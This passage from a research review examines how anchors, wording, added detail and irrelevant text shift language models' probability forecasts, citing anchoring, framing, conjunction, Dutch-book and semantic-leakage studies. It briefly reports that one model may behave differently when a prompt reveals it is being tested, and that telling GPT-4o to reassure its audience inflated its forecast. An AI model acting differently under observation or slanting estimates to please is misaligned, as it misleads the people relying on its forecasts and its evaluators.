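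With random anchors, this format lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 and raised that of gpt-oss-120B from 0.04 to 0.20. Both changes could be noise, since the 95% intervals run from a fall of 1.96 to a rise of 0.72 for Qwen3-8B and from a fall of 0.78 to a rise of 1.13 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had almost no anchoring to remove. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to use five estimates to protect against anchors, although it does not rule out a benefit for weaker models.

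On other tasks, the format made some models worse. In one, Jhang told a model that something had happened and then asked for its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error of gpt-oss-120B by 10.7 percentage points and reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2. In a later experiment with other models, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the error on base-rate problems by 2.75 points. When Jhang compared weighted and unweighted averages of the same replies, the errors differed by only 0.05 points, so the increase came almost entirely from the request changing the estimates, not from the weighting.

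### Known facts and invented quantities

A model may have memorised the answers to Jhang's questions, but it cannot have memorised the outcome of an unprecedented event. The anchoring experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) comes closer to this situation by comparing general-knowledge questions with questions of the same structure about invented commodities. It tested only gpt-oss-120B. Bose also varied whether the prompt revealed that the study was about anchoring, and whether it gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none.

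The median index for general knowledge was 0.000 in all six combinations of these conditions. For invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model essentially returned the anchor. Naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt made little difference, whereas the same model showed a clear framing effect only when the prompt named the framing experiment. Bose gives a typical index of about 0.49 for people, far from both results.

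Bose uses the median because 3–4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude larger than the anchor, which was implausibly small in those cases. A few such answers can dominate an average. Jhang averaged across questions, so a few extreme answers may explain why Jhang's interval for this model was so wide.

Bose first described the result as mechanical, then added that using the anchor as the estimate may be entirely rational when the quantity is invented, because the anchor is the only information in the prompt.

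One reasonable rule could produce both results. Suppose a forecaster has an estimate whose error has variance v, and treats the anchor as an independent estimate whose error has variance a. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the anchor a weight of v / (v + a). The anchoring index equals this weight, because the answer moves by that fraction of any change in the anchor. The index is therefore close to 0 for a well-known fact, where v is close to 0, and close to 1 for an invented quantity, where v is very large. If the estimate and the anchor are equally reliable, the index is 0.5. If the forecaster knows that the anchor is random, a is infinite and the index should be 0.

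Bose's result therefore does not show an error. Even an explicitly random anchor would not show one if the quantity were invented, because a model with no information has to write some number, and the random one is no worse than any other. A random number can make an estimate worse only if the model has some useful knowledge, so a test also needs questions that range from well known through half known to unknown. Bose's design allows for such questions, but Bose has not yet tested them.

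Jhang's results for "reliable" numbers do not fill this gap. An average index of 0.49 could mean that Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about halfway toward the number on every question, which would resemble graded use of evidence. It could also mean that the model adopted the number completely on about half of the questions and ignored it on the rest, which would resemble the all-or-nothing pattern that Bose found.

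Whether a model resists an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, ACL 2026) found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate, according to the summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026). This fits the calculation above if v stands for the model's own uncertainty and not for its actual error. A model that gives 2% for an unprecedented event whatever number precedes the question may therefore be confident in a bad estimate.

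Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, for example to make it follow instructions. A small comparison in the pathway study doesn't support the idea that models that follow instructions well are better at disregarding irrelevant material.

### Tracing an anchor through a model

Owusu and colleagues investigated which parts of a model carry the effect of an anchor. For each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the base version, before post-training, with a version trained to follow instructions.

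The researchers converted 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the truth, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one question, the truth was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The model had to answer with a letter, so the researchers could read its preferences from the scores of nine tokens. They also changed the order of the options, since models can favour certain letters or positions.

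Each prompt opened with an irrelevant sentence that mentioned a slot machine and contained one of the anchors. A matched control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of Xs that took up the same number of tokens. Any difference between the two answers therefore came from the anchor, not from the prompt's length or the mention of a slot machine.

In all four models, low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, these shifts were 14% and 20% of the range of options. Because the options spanned the distance between the anchors, adding the shifts gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.34. The same sum is 0.25 for the base Qwen model, 0.08 for the base Llama model and 0.09 for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Instruction tuning thus increased anchoring in Qwen but made almost no difference in Llama.

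The researchers traced the effect by subtracting the logit of the anchor option from that of the correct option. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. When the difference falls by 0.69, the odds of the correct option against the anchor option halve. High anchors lowered the difference by an average of 7.1 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, while low anchors lowered it by only 0.12 in the base Llama model. The correlation between changes in the difference and shifts in the average answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, so in some cases the difference is a rough measure of anchoring.

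The next step was patching, which means running a model on one prompt while replacing some of its internal signals with those recorded on another. Owusu and colleagues treated each model as a network of connected components, such as attention heads. If replacing the signal on one connection changes the logit difference, that connection carries part of the anchor's effect. There were too many connections to test individually, so they estimated the effect of each one from how much its signal differed between the two prompts and how sensitive the logit difference was to that signal. They then ranked the connections by these estimates.

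To check a ranking, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, left the highest-ranked connections alone and replaced all other signals with those from the anchored prompt. They use "faithfulness" for the share of the anchor's change in the logit difference that the connections left alone recover. If the logit difference is 5 with the control prompt, 1 with the anchored prompt and 4 in the mixed run, faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 75%.

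They calculated faithfulness for sets of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarised the results as the area under the curve. The best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while methods that ranked whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. This suggests that the effect travels along particular routes between components rather than coming from a few biased components. But the area includes sets so large that they recover most of the effect almost automatically. With 5% of the connections, faithfulness for low anchors was 0.92 in the base Qwen model but only 0.41 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The routes are therefore much less compact in some models than the summary scores suggest.

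The models processed low and high anchors through largely the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% were the same for both, and a set identified with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Sets transferred less well between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the faithfulness of the top 5% fell from 0.92 to 0.29 when the researchers used the ranking from the instruction-tuned version. A fix for anchoring designed on a base model might therefore fail after post-training.

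These results don't show that the routes are specific to irrelevant numbers. The control prompt had no number in its slot-machine sentence, so the comparison would pick up anything a model does with a number in that position. The same connections may carry useful numbers, such as a base rate in a forecasting question. If so, disabling the connections would make the model ignore evidence as well as anchors. Owusu and colleagues warn that anchoring may work differently when a model writes an open-ended answer. The four models they tested are also far smaller than those people usually consult for forecasts.

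### From quantities to probabilities of new events

A question about an unprecedented event is more like a question about Bose's invented quantities than one about general knowledge, because the model has no stored answer to retrieve. The likeness is only partial, because the model can still have relevant evidence, as the system that gave 7% for the halving of colds did about viruses, vaccines and the project's schedule. In most serious forecasts, the model has relevant knowledge but not enough to determine the answer. Bose has not yet tested such cases, and they are where following an irrelevant number would do the most damage.

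Studies that put an irrelevant number before a question about the probability of a real future event are hard to find. Lou and Sun asked about real future prices and temperatures, but these usually have long records. The prompts tested on probability questions in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) include one meant to counter anchoring. Testing such a prompt can show whether it improves forecasts, but measuring how far an anchor moves an estimate requires comparing the estimates given after high and low numbers.

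The closest results for percentages come from a small pilot by Jhang. It used problems about the combined rate in two groups, with irrelevant high and low anchors. When GPT-4o mini gave five estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, its answers were 3.3 percentage points higher with the high anchor. On a scale from 0 to 13, the difference was equivalent to 0.9 points. The pilot is suggestive at best, because each condition had only four problems and the model could calculate all the answers.

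If anchors also raised small probabilities by 3.3 points, a forecast of 1% would become 4.3%, more than quadrupling the estimated risk. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The shift might instead be constant in log-odds, in which case an anchor that raises 50% to 53.3% would raise 1% only to about 1.1%.

Real prompts also rarely label numbers as randomly generated, as Jhang's did, so a model has to infer what each number is evidence for. For example, a question about whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade uses 30% to define the event. That threshold helps a forecaster judge how hard the event is to bring about, but it gives no reason for the probability to be near 30%. A model's estimate could still drift towards it. Other numbers in a prompt, such as a market price, may deserve a great deal of weight.

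A model's answer can match a number in the prompt without being copied from it. In one of Jhang's later experiments, models solved story problems that contained several percentages, and some answers matched one of them. Smaller answer scales sharply reduced the matches but increased the average error. Some matches may have disappeared because the number no longer fitted on the scale. Counting matches is therefore a poor substitute for changing the number and comparing the answers.

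The anchor moved estimates much more for invented quantities, where the model had no other information, than for known ones. The second part of the hypothesis about unprecedented events predicts this contrast, but a forecaster who weighed the evidence perfectly would also show it, provided that the anchor might be informative. The stronger evidence so far comes from explicitly random numbers, which had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, though these models could already answer most of the questions. If random numbers had as little effect on estimates for events about which the models were truly uncertain, irrelevant numbers would be a minor route for surface influence in strong models, and the main risk would come from numbers whose relevance is unclear.

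## How wording and added detail move an estimate

Like irrelevant numbers, a prompt's description of an event can influence the estimate. Probability theory limits how much the choice of words and details should change it, so researchers can detect some errors in estimates for unprecedented events without knowing how likely the events are.

### Two rules for any set of estimates

Imagine asking a model how likely it is that, before 2040, some country will start cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols without other governments' consent. No country has done this. The model answers 4%. In a new conversation, someone asks about a story instead: a heatwave kills 200,000 people in one summer, hospitals run out of ice, and before 2040 the government sends up aircraft to release aerosols without consulting anyone. The model answers 9%. (Both numbers are invented.)

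Every future in which the story comes true is also one in which a country acts alone to release aerosols, so the story can't be more likely than the short description. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), where B is the release and A is the rest of the story. A pair of estimates that breaks this rule contains a conjunction error. Coherent estimates might be 20% for such a heatwave and 9% for a release after one, which makes 1.8% for both. Adding the hospitals can't raise that figure. The model may instead have estimated how likely a release is if the heatwave happens, which may well exceed 4%.

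The second rule is that two descriptions of the same futures must get the same probability. If a treaty has a 30% chance of entering into force by 2035, it has a 70% chance of not doing so. A model that gives a 30% chance that the treaty enters into force by 2035 and a 55% chance that it does not has in effect given the treaty both a 30% and a 45% chance. This is a framing effect, a change in the answer when the same facts appear in equivalent words. The wordings must be strictly equivalent. "The treaty fails" is not equivalent to "the treaty does not enter into force by 2035", because a treaty that misses 2035 could still enter into force later.

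### Conjunction errors from GPT-3 to GPT-5

The best-known conjunction error comes from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read a description of Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist, and they thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), but it was approximately right on a problem about taxis in which people tend to neglect the base rate. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT preferred "an artist who likes to read" to "an artist" in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 for people.

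These models are now obsolete, and the Linda problem is so famous that newer models may have memorised the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested the AI decision model Jev on the original version of such a problem and an edited one. Jev was right in all 500 trials of the original and wrong in all 500 trials of the edited version. It may have recognised the textbook problem without applying the rule behind it. One edited version can't show how common such failures are, but the result does show that a correct answer to the original is weak evidence that a model is applying the rule.

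Psychologists often attribute the conjunction error to representativeness, but other causes are possible. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) mentions that participants may understand "and" or "probability" differently from the experimenters. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people may reason correctly and still make the error because their estimates are noisy. If someone's underlying estimates are 10% for B and 9% for "A and B", and their answers vary around these with a standard deviation of 2 points, they will rate the conjunction higher about 36% of the time, even though resemblance plays no part.

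Zhu and Griffiths looked for incoherence in judgments about the future. In a paper from 2024, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in 2025, and half concerned larger changes by that year, such as unemployment in Europe rising above 20%. For each pair, the models estimated A, B, "A and B", "A or B" and each event without the other. The researchers then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

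P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models produced sums that deviated from zero, in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were closest to zero, and the deviation grew with each extra added term. Larger models' sums deviated less.

A pull towards 50% would produce this pattern. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model behaves as if it drew N samples of the event and combined them with a prior expectation centred on 50%. Its average answer is then

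N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

where θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying 2% becomes 11.6%. Each answer contains the same constant of 10 points, so one extra added term makes the sum 10 points too high.

The same calculation can produce conjunction errors if a more complex event gets fewer samples. An underlying 9% for "A and B" becomes 22.7% with four samples, while an underlying 10% for B becomes only 18% with eight. The formula predicts both incoherence and inflated estimates for rare events, although nothing in it depends on what the events resemble. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data fit the noise account about as well.

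A more recent model did much better. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win both Ohio and Missouri. In each conversation, GPT-5 played one of these people, with the same age, gender, education and home state. It broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its conjunction judgments, compared with 58.5% for the people. People rated the conjunction more likely than both of its parts in 37% of their errors, while GPT-5 did so in only 0.5% of its errors.

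These rates count a one-point excess the same as a thirty-point excess. Each question also came with GPT-5's seven most recent answers, which may have helped keep its estimates consistent, and the researchers did not vary that number. To check whether information about the 2020 winner helped GPT-5, they asked about unnamed candidates in 2028 instead. The error rate fell to 12.9%, so hindsight doesn't explain the good result. But even a future presidential election has many precedents.

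GPT-5 also made errors with "A or B", giving it a lower probability than A or B alone in 18.7% of cases. Across the simulated people, this error and the conjunction error had a correlation of 0.97, which Imannezhad and colleagues relate to a "quantum" model of judgment in which the order of considering events matters. Subtraction could also explain the correlation, because it can turn a conjunction error into an "A or B" error. Suppose GPT-5 gives "Biden wins Ohio" a 20% chance but makes a conjunction error by giving "Biden wins Ohio and Trump wins Missouri" 22%. If it then subtracts 22% from 100% to estimate "Trump wins Ohio or Biden wins Missouri", it gets 78%, which is less than the 80% for "Trump wins Ohio".

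Unlike the election questions, Jhang's 20 character sketches contained a story that made a conjunction look typical. Each sketch came with a statement that fitted the person, a less likely statement, and the two combined, as with the birdwatcher who drives a truck. The models judged the statements either in separate conversations or together in one. Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely statement from that of the combination. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, this difference was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the models judged the statements in separate conversations.

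A model can show that gap without making any conjunction errors. For example, it could give the less likely statement 10% and the combination 6% in separate conversations, then 10% and 3.5% when asked together, which is a gap of 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini on its high setting gave the combination a lower probability on average than the less likely statement, even in separate conversations. Asking the questions together makes the conjunction rule easier to notice and also removes variation between conversations, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. All the gaps were below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest gap of practical interest.

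Conjunction errors also seem uncommon in other recent models. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) found error rates of 0–10% across five models. But in 27–47% of cases, the same models broke the rule that an estimate should keep moving in one direction as the evidence for that direction gets stronger. A model can thus pass tests of the conjunction rule and still respond erratically to added detail.

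### Asking about success or failure

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios without base rates for their main experiment. One prompt asked for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and another asked for the probability that it would not happen. The two answers should add up to 100%. Across 16 models, the average sum ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. GPT-5.4 averaged 110%, so its estimate of the chance of success was on average 10 points higher than the one implied by its estimate of the chance of failure.

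If a model's estimates for a project's success and failure add up to 110%, this suggests that, on balance, the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. Someone who asks such a model how likely a disaster is may therefore end up more worried than someone who asks how likely the world is to avoid it. Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism, but this label is misleading, because a model that gives every project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure is very optimistic, and its answers add up to 100%.

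When the scenario stated a base rate, the discrepancy disappeared in every model. This supports the second part of the hypothesis, that surface features matter more when precedents are scarce, but only weakly, because repeating a number from the prompt takes no judgment. The 60 scenarios also had plausible probabilities between 20% and 80%, so the results may not apply to events with a chance of 1%.

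The size of the effect depends partly on post-training. Post-training raised the sum in all four Llama models that Cho and Koshiyama compared before and after, and lowered it in all five Qwen models. The sum rose from 96.9% to 112.2% in Llama-3.1-70B and fell from 116.1% to 99.9% in Qwen3-14B. Models therefore don't learn to overrate the named outcome from human writing alone.

Some framing effects are failures of arithmetic. Jhang wrote problems about two groups, with answers that could be calculated. In one example, 60% of people are in a group with a success rate of 45%, and 40% are in a group with a success rate of 40%, so the overall rate is 43%. A second version gave the failure rates, 55% and 60%, but still asked for the success rate. Four compact or open models gave answers that differed by 9.2 points on average between the two versions. When the models worked through the arithmetic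 first, the difference fell to zero.

A model that fails to convert the probability of failure into the probability of success answers 57% instead of 43%, so a few such errors are enough to produce a large average difference. For an unprecedented event, there is rarely a calculation that would reveal the error.

Bose studied choices between a sure outcome and a gamble in a story about a disease outbreak. People typically choose the sure option about 50 percentage points more often when the options describe gains than when they describe losses. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was only 2 points when the prompt presented the task as routine. It rose to 62 points when the prompt named the framing experiment, with the model choosing the sure gain 99% of the time and the sure loss 38% of the time.

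With an invented story about a logistics failure, naming the experiment produced an even larger difference, of 79 points. If the model had only recalled the published result, the familiar story should have shown the larger effect. The model may instead have learned how subjects in framing experiments behave, or it may change its behaviour when the prompt reveals that it is being tested. Giving the experiment a wrong name would help to separate these explanations, but Bose has not yet done this. The comparison used only one story of each kind. Without the name, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, which left little room for a framing effect to appear.

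Framing effects do appear in tests of other models. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models to advise on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. One version of a prompt might mention a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the other a 40% chance of not getting it. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common change was from uncertain with the positive wording to no with the negative one.

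GPT-4o mini changed its answer in 63% of cases when a chance of success was reworded as the equivalent chance of failure, and the other six models did so in 22–33%. The failure wording also raised the models' risk scores by an average of 0.29 on a five-point scale. The increase was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, and only 0.11 when it was 80%. In a smaller follow-up with three models, answers differed much more between the two wordings than between repeats of a single wording, so noise was not the main cause. Rewriting the probability in a standard form reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%.

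These prompts included the probability, so Zhang and colleagues measured how wording affects a model's advice, not how it affects the model's estimate. Both effects matter to someone planning for a new risk, who could get the same estimate as a colleague but opposite advice about how cautious to be.

### Turning contradictions into a sure loss

Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions that involve several answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) checks a whole set of answers at once by treating each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that guarantees a profit. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

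Andrews and Sarkar gave the models a stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, without the company's name, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within certain ranges. The four basic ranges were a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, with one standard deviation separating small from large. Each event consisted of one, two or three of these ranges, which gives 14 events. They asked about each event in a separate conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date.

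In one especially incoherent case, the answers were 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for either. A trader could buy bets that pay $1 on each of the first two outcomes for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell a $1 bet on the third for 81.67 cents. If the change is small, the trader collects $1 on one of the bought bets and owes $1 on the sold one. If the change is large, no bet pays. The trader keeps 3.34 cents either way, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three bets. Moving each answer by 1.1 percentage points would remove the contradiction, so this figure also measures its size.

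By this measure, gpt-oss-120B was the most coherent of 15 models, with an average sure loss of 0.2 cents per dollar, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, at 20 cents. More coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores, but the scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Random variation does not explain the contradictions in gpt-oss-120B, which repeated 95% of its answers exactly in all five runs. The contradictions almost disappeared when one prompt listed all 14 events, but people rarely ask for forecasts this way.

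The check doesn't require outcomes, so it also works for events that have not yet happened. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on the first trading day after 2, 5 and 10 years. The average sure losses were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.77 cents per dollar, three to four times the figure for the next day. Distance in time may not explain the increase, because the losses didn't grow between 2 and 10 years and the prompt was also more complicated, with an instruction to assume that the company would still be on the stock exchange. Although these events are unresolved, they are hardly unprecedented, because daily stock returns have a long record.

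### Who is asking, and who said it

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of these notes made gpt-oss-120B significantly less coherent, and some increased the sure loss about tenfold. The largest effects came from a note reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and one saying that the person felt optimistic. Even mentions of a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% increased the sure loss.

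A number can cause contradictions by moving every answer towards it. If a model moves its estimates for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, the two add up to more than 100%. The phone battery detail is also close to the missing test of how anchors affect forecasts. But Andrews and Sarkar report only the rise in incoherence, not how far the estimates moved towards 70%. The coffee detail had an effect too, so the number may not have caused the rise.

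Telling a model to reassure its audience may also change its estimate. In an informal pilot, GPT-4o was asked how likely it was that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would be solved before 2040. Telling the model that its audience was a researcher or a policy-maker made little difference, but telling it to reassure that audience raised the estimate, apparently by nearly 30 percentage points. The pilot used a single question, an old model and eight conversations per condition. The model may have given a higher estimate because it took the instruction as a request for one, but the forecast is less useful to the user whatever the reason.

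In the two models that Cho and Koshiyama tested, changing "a person" considering a plan to "you" or "your friend" moved estimates by less than 2 points. Adding a sentence of good or bad news had a much larger effect. Estimates were 20.5 points higher with good news than with bad news for GPT-5.4, and 25.8 points higher for Claude Sonnet. But the added sentences typically gave relevant information that a forecaster should use, such as that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, or no experience with start-ups.

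Presenting new information as fact or as hearsay can also affect an estimate. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading a sentence that made it more or less likely. The sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the estimate moved significantly further in the expected direction with the first wording, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. It is reasonable to discount an anonymous report, but in several configurations the second wording also made the estimate more likely to move in the wrong direction, which discounting alone would not cause.

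### Coherent answers can still follow resemblance

The tests above detect contradictions but don't identify their cause. Noise, a bias towards 50% and arithmetic errors can all make answers incoherent, even if the model never compares the event with a similar case. Answers based on surface similarity can also be coherent. In the treaty example, weighting past treaties by how similar their subjects sounded gave the new treaty a 65% chance of meeting its target, compared with 16% when the weights were based on the countries' incentives. The weights based on subject also gave it a 35% chance of missing the target, so the two answers add up to 100%.

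Those weights also satisfy the conjunction rule. The estimate for "A and B" is the share of the total weight that belongs to past cases in which both happened. B happened in all of these cases, so the estimate for B can't be lower. A forecaster who judged every treaty by its subject could therefore pass every test in this section and never lose money to a Dutch book, even while quadrupling their estimate of the treaty's chances.

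The formula breaks the rule only if the weights change from one question to the next, which a vivid story could cause. The model might give more weight to failed climate negotiations when it reads the short question about aerosols, and to governments that acted alone in an emergency when it reads the heatwave story. To detect this, an experimenter could replace the heatwave with a detail that fits the event less well but is equally likely to accompany it.

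In the coherent version of the example, the estimate is 4% for a release and 1.8% for a release preceded by the heatwave, which is 45% of the total. Releases by countries whose names begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet might account for a similar share. If so, noise should cause about as many conjunction errors with either detail, while resemblance should cause more with the heatwave. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for an unprecedented event.

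## How irrelevant passages and retrieved news move a forecast

The question is often a small part of what a forecasting model reads. The system that estimated a 7% chance of colds being halved cited 212 sources, and people who ask a chatbot for a forecast may paste in an article or some notes. Some of this text is relevant to whether the event will happen, but the rest only shares a name or topic with it.

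### Semantic leakage

GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call it "semantic leakage" when an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. Psychologists call a similar effect in people "priming", in which seeing one word changes how someone responds to a related word that follows.

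The leakage test used 109 prompts. Each mentioned a concept, as in "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and was paired with a control prompt that omitted it, "His favorite food is". After a model completed both prompts, a separate program scored how close in meaning each completion was to the concept, here "koalas". The pair counted as 1 if the test completion was closer, 0 if the control completion was closer and 0.5 if they tied. The leak rate is the average over all pairs, and it should be about 50% if the concept has no effect on the completions.

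All 13 models leaked, at rates from 61% to 86% depending partly on which program measured the similarity. Three were GPT models and ten were Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two people who did not know the study's purpose broadly agreed with the programs, putting the rate for the largest Llama 3 model at 67%, compared with 71–77% from the programs. Llama models generally leaked more after training to follow instructions.

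A leak rate measures how often a concept pulls the answer towards it, not how far. It also doesn't show whether the model's answer was unreasonable. Someone who mentions koalas just before asking about food may intend a connection, which is Schwarz's objection again, and a man who likes yellow might conceivably enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, ruled out the second possibility by making the two sentences about different people: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models they tested still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

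Their next experiment measured the size of the effect in log-odds, using 124 concepts that people stereotypically associate with women or men. The researchers compared the probabilities of "She" and "He" as the next word after a sentence such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with those after a neutral sentence. In four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the log-odds moved towards the stereotype by an average of 0.81. The shift was 0.66 when the person only walked past the store.

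Chen and colleagues treat both sentences as uninformative, but shopping for cosmetics is real evidence about someone's gender, while walking past the shop is hardly any, so a careful judge would react much more to the first. The models reacted almost equally to both, which is better evidence of surface association than either shift alone. These are token probabilities from models without post-training, so elicited probabilities may behave differently. If an irrelevant passage raised the log-odds of a forecast by 0.66, a 2% forecast would become 3.8%.

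Irrelevant context can have a much smaller effect on choices between fixed options. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes showing small models irrelevant images before a moral choice. The largest shifts were in Gemma 3 4B, where unpleasant images lowered the probability of the moral option by a little over 1%. Irrelevant text had a somewhat stronger effect than images.

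### Do larger models leak more?

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, ran the koala-style prompts on four Qwen2.5 models. By one measure of similarity, the leak rate rose from 69% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 3-billion model, then fell to 75% in the 7-billion model. The peak is partly an artefact, because the 3-billion model often just repeated the concept. The two smallest models sometimes leaked less because they produced the same continuation regardless of what came before it.

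A different test produced a much sharper increase. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. A reader model then had to pick which of two stories went with that word, so guessing would be right half the time. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but the reader was right 84% of the time for the 70-billion model. In the Gemma 3 family, the figure was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Among recent commercial models, it was 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5.4, so with GPT-5.4 the reader chose the wrong story more often than the right one.

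For emotional tone, the trend is reversed. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, put a sentence such as "I lost my keys on the way here" before an unrelated one for the model to finish. Within a model family, larger models carried over less of the first sentence's mood, although the largest had only 8 billion parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't predict how much irrelevant text affects a model's output.

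The type of answer may matter more. Holtzman and West found no leakage in short jokes, largely because the models kept telling the same ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. A story involves many choices with no right answer, such as its setting and main character, and an irrelevant word can influence any of them. A forecast ends in one number, which leaves less room for that influence. But a forecasting agent may first choose what to search for and which past cases to discuss, and those choices are nearly as open as a story's.

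### Irrelevant facts in logic puzzles

Logic puzzles have an advantage over stories about koalas because their rules determine exactly what is relevant. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses puzzles built from invented words, so that models cannot rely on associations from their training. A puzzle might state that all Kitylus glow, that Atools and Deraws are both types of Kitylu, and that Bem is an Atool. Bem therefore glows. The next message adds that Deraws do not glow. This concerns the same property and a closely related group, but Bem is not a Deraw, so the answer should stay the same.

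Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of such irrelevant updates. GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%.

A model that never changed its answer would also score perfectly on irrelevant updates, and GPT-5.1 rarely changes its answer on some puzzles. In a set about general rules with exceptions, it was right only 3.5% of the time when new information should have changed its "yes" to "no". It changed its answer more readily in puzzles about types and subtypes, where its accuracy was 25 percentage points lower for updates that contradicted its answer than for updates that supported it. For Gemma-4-31B, this gap was also 25 points on the subtype puzzles but only 9 on the rule puzzles, so its near-perfect score on irrelevant updates is better evidence that it can tell what is relevant.

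Negative wording alone misled Llama-3.1-70B. When a puzzle had already ruled out a claim and a further update only sounded negative, the model classified the update as weakening the claim 84% of the time, although the correct answer was that it had no effect. People might well make the same mistake.

These models answered "yes", "no" or "unknown", so the test cannot detect whether an irrelevant fact moves a probability from 2% to 4%. News is also much harder to sort as relevant or irrelevant than puzzle rules are, because an article can be slightly relevant.

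### What ten news snippets did to forecasts

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested how news affects models' answers to real forecasting questions. They took 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025, with 25 on each of six subjects. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question once without news and once with up to ten snippets from a search engine. They removed any article published after the question was written. The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct, averaged across the four models.

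| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Over all six subjects, accuracy barely changed with news, going from 63.7% to 62.2%. Three of the models accounted for all of the harm. GPT-5 did at least as well with news on every subject, and its overall accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66%. DeepSeek-R1's correct answers on entertainment fell from 17 to 10. With only 25 questions per subject and one run of each, several of the smaller differences may be noise.

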